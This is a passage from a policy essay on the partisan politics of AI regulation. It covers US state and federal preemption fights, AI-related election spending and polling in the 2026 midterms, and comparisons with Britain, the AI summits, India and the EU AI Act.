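The Colorado law, which addressed a worry that commentators assign to the left, fared worst of the laws that governors signed. Colorado's Democrats passed it in 2024, and the legislature postponed it before it could take effect. Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people when a company uses AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends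 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

SB 53 and the Colorado law differ in whom they burden as well as in how they were framed, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that discrimination is a weaker frame than catastrophe. SB 53 affects a handful of very rich companies, one of which asked for the law. The Colorado law would have affected any business that used AI to choose employees or tenants, so it had many more opponents, including small firms with no view on the politics of bias. A law against catastrophe that imposed duties on every business in the state might well have met the same fate.

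### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025, House Republicans passed Donald Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote, with no Democratic support. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million for broadband and AI projects, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

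Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, did the most to defeat the moratorium. She had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with some exceptions, but then withdrew, saying that it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Parents worried about chatbots, Nashville's musicians about AI imitations of their voices, and conservatives about censorship. Blackburn could reject the moratorium because of biased moderation and still vote with a Democrat who rejected it because of biased hiring software.

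The senators agreed less than the result suggests. Once Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium was certain to fail, so senators who wanted to override state laws lost nothing by voting to remove it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Republican leaders in Congress were trying again within months.

In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues found that majorities of both Democrats (66 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) wanted strict regulation of AI. After they adjusted for ideology, income, age and other characteristics, party had no significant effect on support. The poll question referred only to regulation by "the government", so the results don't show whether people preferred state or federal rules.

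### Preemption after the vote

Preemption is the overriding of state laws by a federal law or order on the same subject. In late 2025 Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. According to Broadband Breakfast, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

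A president can't repeal a state law by signing an order, as Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, pointed out within days of the signing. The order could, however, threaten states with lawsuits and lost money, and ask Congress for a law. Both the threats and the request used framing. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force a model to produce false results, which presents a rule against bias as a threat to accuracy. It also promised that the law Trump wanted from Congress would leave state protections for children alone.

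The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, extended the argument about truth. Under its theory, a developer that changes accurate answers to satisfy a state law may be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids. In July 2026 the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, and no court has settled the question.

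Some state Republicans kept resisting. A week before Trump signed his order, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an "AI bill of rights" that would give parents control over their children's chatbots and let local governments refuse data centres. He argued that an executive order could not stop a state legislature from acting. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced a bill to make the largest developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that it firmly opposed the bill and that amendments could not fix it. The bill did not pass.

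The Utah case shows the limits of the child-safety frame. Fiefia's bill covered both harm to children and catastrophic risk, and the White House opposed all of it despite its promise about children. The administration seems willing to accept a law aimed at a particular product for children, but not duties on the developers of the most advanced models.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for what it called a "minimally burdensome national standard". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published in June. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have undergone an audit every six months. Although Trahan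 had co-written the draft, House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates joined them. A safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to be transparent about risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover almost exactly these subjects. The bill would not affect state protections for children, rules for businesses that use AI, or laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. The state laws most exposed to it are therefore those about catastrophe, although Obernolte and Trahan share that concern and want to address it nationally.

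In November Trahan called for a different form of preemption, "floor preemption", under which a state law stands if it protects people more than the federal one does. The federal minimum wage works this way, since a state may require a higher wage but not a lower one. If Congress gave companies seven days to report a serious incident, New York's 72-hour limit would stand, but California's usual 15-day limit would be preempted. A state law that required faster reports than the federal one but fewer audits would be harder to judge, because someone would have to decide whether it was "more protective" overall.

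As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a preemption law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a law on the White House's terms less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

### Where Congress divides

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) used a scorecard that rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 ("AI Skeptic") to 5 ("AI Booster"), based on votes and public statements. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

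If safety were a left-wing worry in Congress, the Democrats' average score on it should have been clearly more sceptical than the Republicans'. But an average can hide a split within a party. Republicans include both Josh Hawley, who wants companies to be liable for their AI agents, and Cruz, who wanted to stop states from regulating. A single safety score also doesn't distinguish members worried about chatbots for children from those worried about losing control of AI.

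The gap on data centres is odd because majorities of both parties' voters told Annenberg they opposed new ones in their area. Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Republican politicians had a reason to favour data centres more than their voters did, because Trump had made AI central to his economic policy. In August he wrote that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

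As the election approached, some Republicans tried to close this gap. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the power lines and other grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill failed, and his opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran an advertisement accusing him of giving away $2.5 billion to "out of state corporations and billionaires". The advertisement presented data centres as a favour to the rich and didn't mention what AI does.

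### What the money bought

Political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, according to Gage. The tech right spent $27.9 million of this, and committees of the AI safety faction and the AI populists spent the other $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker, which put the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. The side that wants more regulation had plenty of money, much of it from Anthropic, an AI company that gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, the safety faction's main network.

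The largest contest between Leading the Future, the tech right's network, and Public First was a Democratic primary in Manhattan that June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

In the November elections, Leading the Future spent money on three competitive races and lost all three. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to the official records available that week. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her, called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other money that autumn went to candidates in safe seats.

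A political committee can make its record look better than it is by backing candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's largest committee, which claimed a success rate of about 92 percent. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A committee can therefore seem powerful by spending a little on many certain winners, and politicians who look only at its success rate may fear it more than they should.

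Public First had some notable successes, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won Pelosi's former San Francisco seat. The network supported candidates of both parties, but its Democrats did much better than its Republicans. The next table counts the general election candidates that Gage names for the two networks, excluding the safe seats that Leading the Future won.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
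|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | 1 won | 3 lost |
| Public First (stronger safeguards) | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |

One could have predicted the results for 12 of these 13 candidates from party alone, without knowing their backers' views on AI. The exception was Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, who won with support from Public First and $13.5 million of help from the cryptocurrency industry. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, was on the winning side because it supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. He beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First.

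Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats in November. Two days after the vote, they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, while Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). In such a year, a group that opposes Republicans in close races will win most of them regardless of what it spends its money on.

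The AI populists' perfect record needs the same caution. Their two committees claimed eleven defeats, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance, but both had targeted Husted, so ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. If each of the nine already had an 85 percent chance of losing (an invented figure) and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23 percent of the time without any help from the populists. The true chance would be higher, because the same national mood affected every race. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat in Los Angeles, so a national mood against Republicans doesn't explain his defeat, but one race isn't enough evidence that the populists caused it.

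### What voters decided about data centres

Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40. By Bonatesta's count, voters passed 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review large developments.

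These votes are better evidence than the candidates' results, because a ballot measure has no party label and isn't tied to an unpopular president. But the places that voted were not typical. Almost half the measures were in Ohio, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote if residents have already organised against a project. Nine of the 40 were non-binding statements of opinion. The votes show that people reject data centres when one could realistically be built nearby, but they don't show a national demand to slow AI down.

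Democrats treated the issue as a way to win elections. Their campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek, nearly twice what all the AI-focused committees spent. Merchant (2026) notes in *A generative election* that Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

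It is unclear whether this advertising worked. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the subject no longer set the parties apart. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had become more sceptical of data centres before he lost. Democrats in harder races may also have been more likely to try the message, in which case they would have done worse anyway.

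### A major factor for 56 percent and the main one for 1 percent

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, whose Republican polling firm Cygnal also surveyed voters after the election, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote", as Mills reports.

Both figures can be right, because one question let people name as many factors as they liked and the other made them choose one. For example, suppose 100 voters are asked whether each of five issues was a major factor in their vote. Ninety say yes to prices, 80 to health care, 75 to Trump, 70 to corruption and 56 to AI and data centres. Asked for the single issue that decided their vote, 50 say prices, 25 Trump, 14 health care, 10 corruption and one AI. (These figures are invented, except the two for AI.) At least 55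 of the 56 people who called AI a major factor put something else above it.

Some of the concern about data centres probably also showed up in polls as concern about the cost of living, because voters' main objection to them, as Reason points out, is that they may raise electricity bills. In NBC's poll that October, only 3 percent named data centres as the country's most important issue, while the cost of living came first. NBC's exit polls likewise found that voters were most concerned about the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*).

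An issue that matters a lot to voters may not affect how they vote. Most Republicans told exit pollsters that they didn't want a data centre in their community, yet they mostly voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most people who opposed data centres voted for Democrats, but many of them would have done so anyway. Similarly, in an exit poll that the advocacy group Climate Power published, battleground voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centres by 21 points (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)), but voters preferred Democrats on nearly every issue that year.

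These polls don't show how many voters were thinking about misinformation or extinction, because the questions covered AI in general or combined it with data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether technology companies would use them to collect more information about people. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry because the world seemed to be moving out of their control. Voters may direct this anger at data centres because they can't vote on a language model, but their town can refuse a particular building.

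Voters can rank AI low and still want politicians to act on it. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians are therefore unlikely to lose votes by regulating AI, though they may not lose many by ignoring it either.

### Should one party own the cause?

Advocates of regulation disagree about how to use this support. Public First funds candidates in both parties. The AI populists want taking money from AI companies to hurt candidates politically, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry.

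People who want to keep AI safety bipartisan often cite climate change. In the late 1990s, about the same share of Republicans as Democrats told Gallup that global warming had already begun. A decade later, the share was more than 30 points higher among Democrats. During that decade, the Democrat Al Gore became the best-known advocate of action. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argued in a 2020 paper that Republican voters became sceptical partly in reaction to Democrats they saw in the news. By this reasoning, if Democrats adopt AI safety as their own, Republicans will learn to reject it. Trump has already compared warnings about AI to those about climate change, and the gap between liberals and conservatives over the risk of extinction from AI grew to 17 points in 2026.

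Climate policy also shows that when only one party supports a law, the other can later cut it back. Democrats passed America's largest climate law in 2022, and Republicans ended or cut back many of its clean-energy subsidies in a July 2025 bill. Neither bill got any votes from the other party. Senators had just removed the AI moratorium from the 2025 bill. The moratorium failed in a Republican Senate because enough Republicans opposed it, and they might not have opposed it if state AI laws had been a Democratic cause.

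In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues for welcoming partisan support, because a popular issue makes the politician who adopts it look better without making the issue look worse. Trump backed down on tariffs and on his deployment of federal forces in Minneapolis after intense criticism from Democrats, because both policies were unpopular and the criticism hurt him. Republican attacks on Joe Biden's handling of the border did not make him want a looser border. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record licence plates, many people on the right said they disliked him but agreed with him. The argument applies to partisans on both sides, and garrison also favours funding right-wing groups that work on AI risk.

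Regulation is popular enough for the argument to be plausible. In a Politico survey from September 2026, respondents imagined that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats said they would stop. Wilkins goes too far in inferring that a candidate who opposed AI would crush one who supported it, because respondents were answering a question about an imaginary emergency, and voters choose candidates for many reasons.

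Tariffs are also an imperfect comparison for extinction from AI, because they raised prices that people could see, so voters could judge them without a politician's help. Extinction from AI is more like climate change in the 1990s, a danger that most people know only from what others tell them, and trusted politicians have the most influence over views of such dangers. Data centres are closer to tariffs, and Republican voters did turn against the centres despite Trump. A partisan campaign might therefore do little harm to efforts to limit data centres but considerable harm to efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

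AI also differs from climate change in ways that help the partisan strategy. Climate policy threatened oil and coal jobs in Republican states and meant that ordinary people would pay more for fuel. SB 53 costs most voters nothing, and the companies it regulates are unpopular with both parties' supporters. To oppose AI regulation, Republicans such as Hawley and Blackburn would have to abandon positions they already hold, although many Republicans did so on climate.

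Until January 2029, any federal AI law will need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and Democrats are far short of two-thirds. A cause backed only by Democrats could therefore produce more laws in states like California and New York, but no federal law unless Trump gave way. garrison accepts this and thinks public pressure is the most likely way to move Trump, since he would have to do something he believes is bad for the stock market.

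## Is the division the same outside the United States?

The division is only partly the same. In Britain, as in America, people on the left worry more than people on the right about biased AI. But a Conservative government raised catastrophic risk with world leaders, and a Labour government told its AI institute not to focus on bias. In the European Union, governments of left and right agreed on one law covering discrimination, deepfakes and the most powerful models.

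### Britain on two scales

The British Social Attitudes report of July 2025 is based on a survey of 3,513 adults in October and November 2024. According to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, the respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, so they hadn't volunteered because of strong feelings about technology.

Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's concern about a use of AI from the benefit that person saw in it. Scores run from −3 to +3, and a positive score means that benefit outweighs concern. The table gives average scores for the third of respondents nearest each end of the two scales.

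| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who can get welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Judging whether someone will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
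| Detecting cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People on the right were more favourable to everything except driverless cars. The widest gaps were over the police and the welfare system, where someone can lose their liberty or income because of a mistake. On welfare, 23 percent of the left worried about discrimination, compared with 8 percent of the right. On facial recognition, 63 percent of the left and 45 percent of the right worried that it would lead to false accusations.

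The researchers adjusted for ethnicity, age, income, education and digital skills to see which scale predicted more. After the adjustment, the left-right scale had a statistically significant link with seven of the eight uses, and the libertarian-authoritarian scale with six. But the strongest link was on the libertarian-authoritarian scale. Each point towards its authoritarian end was associated with a 0.52 higher score for police facial recognition, compared with 0.18 for each point to the right on the left-right scale. For welfare, the figures were 0.40 and 0.32.

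Left-right position therefore weakly predicts views on nearly every use of AI. Attitudes to authority better predict views on the most divisive uses, but still not strongly. Even with income, age and other factors included, the statistical model explained only 16 percent of the variation in views on facial recognition and 1 percent for mental health chatbots.

Attitudes to authority also divided people on regulation slightly more than left-right views did. Laws would reassure 77 percent of libertarians, meaning people who put personal freedom first, and 67 percent of authoritarians. The libertarians may have been thinking of laws that restrain the police. Income and digital skills were more strongly linked to support for regulation than either set of political views was.

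The survey had no questions about misinformation or extinction, so it can't show whether the British left fears deepfakes more, or whether either side fears catastrophe more. Worry about jobs must by now extend well beyond the left. In 2026, seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

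### From Bletchley to Paris

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the resulting text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether people misused them or lost control of them.

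The same governments agreed that bias, privacy and deceptive content needed attention, and listed disinformation among the risks that advanced models might amplify. However, their agenda for future work concerned the most advanced systems. A Conservative prime minister had organised the meeting that gave catastrophic risk its highest diplomatic standing, so the fear was not a left-wing cause in Britain.

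By the Paris summit of February 2025, Donald Trump was back in office. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", which is the tech right's charge of regulatory capture. He also promised that American AI would stay free of "ideological bias", and criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for "policing so-called misinformation".

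Vance made an exception for stopping predators from reaching children online, but he objected to stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation. On jobs, he said AI would "never replace human beings". In about fifteen minutes, he brought the American disputes over safety, bias and misinformation to an international audience and rejected the usual left-wing position on each.

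Fox News reported that sixty countries signed the summit's statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but that the United States and Britain refused. Their governments were on opposite sides of politics. Britain's Labour government said the text did not adequately address national security.

### A Labour government sets bias aside

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name was meant to reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would also gain a team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

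The announcement left it unclear how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If so, excluding bias changed little. But a critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* said ministers had earlier committed the institute to tackling a wider range of harms, and was "deeply concerned" that they had cut out bias. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the turn towards defence, saying that advanced models have security weaknesses of their own.

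Britain may have acted partly to follow Washington and partly for economic reasons. The timing suggests the first motive, and "freedom of speech" was an odd thing for a testing institute to rule out. The government's own explanation was economic. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised jobs, growth and lower taxes, but added that none of this was possible without reducing AI's risks.

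Whatever the reason, a left-wing party had kept research on catastrophic misuse and set aside the concern Americans are most likely to call left-wing. Four months later, the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

### New Delhi and a different question

The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The summit's declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) deals with affordable access to AI, skills, scientific research, energy use and economic growth, and includes a short passage on security. It contains nothing about misinformation, bias or catastrophic harm. All the schemes it mentions are voluntary.

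The United States signed this time, along with China, Britain and the EU. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls the American signature noteworthy after the country refused to sign in Paris. The signature is less surprising because the text required so little. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led the American delegation, said his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, also dismissed the concerns of both the ethics camp and the safety camp, criticizing "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and a focus on "safety and speculative risks".

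India's government, led by the Hindu nationalist Narendra Modi, had its own reasons to change the summit's focus. A country that imports most of its advanced AI may worry less about how the technology behaves than about whether its people can afford it. One of the summit's voluntary schemes was a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which here meant sharing resources among countries.

The diplomatic text shows that governments as different as Modi's and Britain's could agree on an agenda that left out both of the fears Americans argue about, misinformation and catastrophe. India still has misinformation, as the fake videos in its 2024 election showed, even though the text doesn't mention it. The text also doesn't show whether Indian parties disagree about AI.

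### One European law for three worries

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses fears of misinformation and catastrophe together. The duties it imposes depend on the danger and take effect in stages.

| Worry | Main duty | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Check data for bias and allow human oversight in high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending | Mainly the system's developer |
| Deepfakes | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | Whoever uses AI to make the deepfake |
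| Systemic risk | Test the model, reduce the dangers found and report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |

In the EU's AI Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society from the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its preamble's examples include weapons, loss of control, and the spread of false or discriminatory content, so the category covers some of what each American camp fears.

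The deepfake rule requires a label but does not ban the content. For satire, the label can appear in a way that doesn't spoil the work. California's law on election deepfakes had no such allowance.

The combination came about gradually. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT, and modelled it on product safety law. The European Parliament then pushed to give fundamental rights a larger place, which the Commission resisted, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models after chatbots became popular.

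### Do European parties divide over it?

Votes on the EU's AI Act as a whole show little division between left and right. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) records that the Council, where national ministers sit, adopted its position unanimously in December 2022. Its members included ministers from nationalist governments in Hungary, Poland and Italy and from governments led by social democrats in Germany and Spain. In March 2024 the Parliament passed the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The largest centre-right group, the European People's Party, had about 175 members, nearly twice the number who opposed the act or abstained.

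A final vote can hide earlier disagreements, because members often accept a compromise they tried to change. In June 2023 the European People's Party wanted to let police use live facial recognition in public to find missing children or prevent terrorist attacks, but the Parliament voted this down. Facial recognition was also the use that divided British respondents most sharply by their attitudes to authority.

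Parties differ more clearly over AI and work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined debates in 33 parliaments and sorted the responses politicians proposed. Investment and help for companies adopting AI made up 55.2 percent, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers 2.3 percent. The radical left mostly wanted restriction. Social democrats saw threat and opportunity about equally but leaned towards adoption, which the radical right and the conventional right both favoured.

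The radical right's position is unexpected because earlier research often linked exposure to automation with votes for radical-right parties. It also differs from the pattern in the United States, where Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon attack AI companies from the right. Radical-right politicians elsewhere may take up the issue if their voters start losing work to AI, but as a group they had not done so in these debates.

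### What the news emphasised

Allaham and colleagues found national differences when they extended their count of news articles to six countries. These are the shares of each country's articles that reported four kinds of risk:

| Country | Misinformation | Discrimination and toxicity | Misuse by malicious actors | Socioeconomic and environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 15.4% | 25.9% | 34.9% | 25.1% |
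| India | 16.4% | 15.5% | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| United Kingdom | 18.4% | 21.2% | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| South Africa | 18.9% | 24.2% | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| United States | 19.5% | 20.2% | 31.1% | 37.3% |
| Australia | 21.9% | 20.5% | 38.6% | 34.5% |

American outlets gave misinformation about the same share of coverage as British and South African outlets did, and a smaller share than Australian outlets. The spread of 6.5 points between Israel and Australia is modest, but much larger than the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States, which was less than one point. On discrimination, by contrast, the gap between the American left and right was about as wide as the gap between Israel and India.

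The sample contains only articles in English, which is a serious limitation for Israel, where most people read the news in Hebrew, and for India. The five countries outside the United States supplied only about a third of the articles. The researchers suggest that South Africa's history of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East could explain the attention to discrimination in those places, but they did not test this.

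In their separate study of 27 countries, Allaham and colleagues found the widest differences between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in Europe. Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 52.1 percent of articles from left-wing European outlets, compared with 34.3 percent of European articles overall. Right-wing outlets covered unsafe content, which includes child abuse images and sexual deepfakes, about twice as often as left-wing ones. American politicians divide similarly, with bias more prominent on the left and children's safety prominent on the populist right. But left-wing outlets supplied just 2.5 percent of the European articles, so a few publications could have produced much of the difference.

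### Which parts are American?

The left's greater concern about discrimination seems to extend beyond American politics, since it also appears in British opinion and European news. The weak link between ideology and support for rules also seems to hold outside the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) analyzed 14,239 survey responses and found that seeing AI as a high risk was strongly linked to people's preferences on regulation, while being on the left or the right made little difference.

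The way American politicians group these worries depends more on their institutions. No political group has a majority in the European Parliament, so supporters of the AI Act needed votes from both sides of the centre and could win them by including rules that each side wanted. Joe Biden's executive order covered a similar range of worries, but he could issue it, and Trump could revoke it, without votes from the other party.

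Competition between two main parties is not enough to produce the American division, however. Labour and the Conservatives had alternated in government for a century, yet Labour kept the institute that Sunak founded and narrowed its work without a dispute between the parties. Neither party had spent years accusing the other of using officials, researchers and technology companies to silence it, as Republicans had accused Democrats.

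The First Amendment also strengthens that accusation, because it makes American judges suspicious of laws on political speech. European governments have more freedom to regulate what platforms carry, and most mainstream parties there accept some regulation. But several European nationalist parties already call the Digital Services Act censorship, as Vance did in Paris, so "misinformation" could become a partisan word in European AI policy too.
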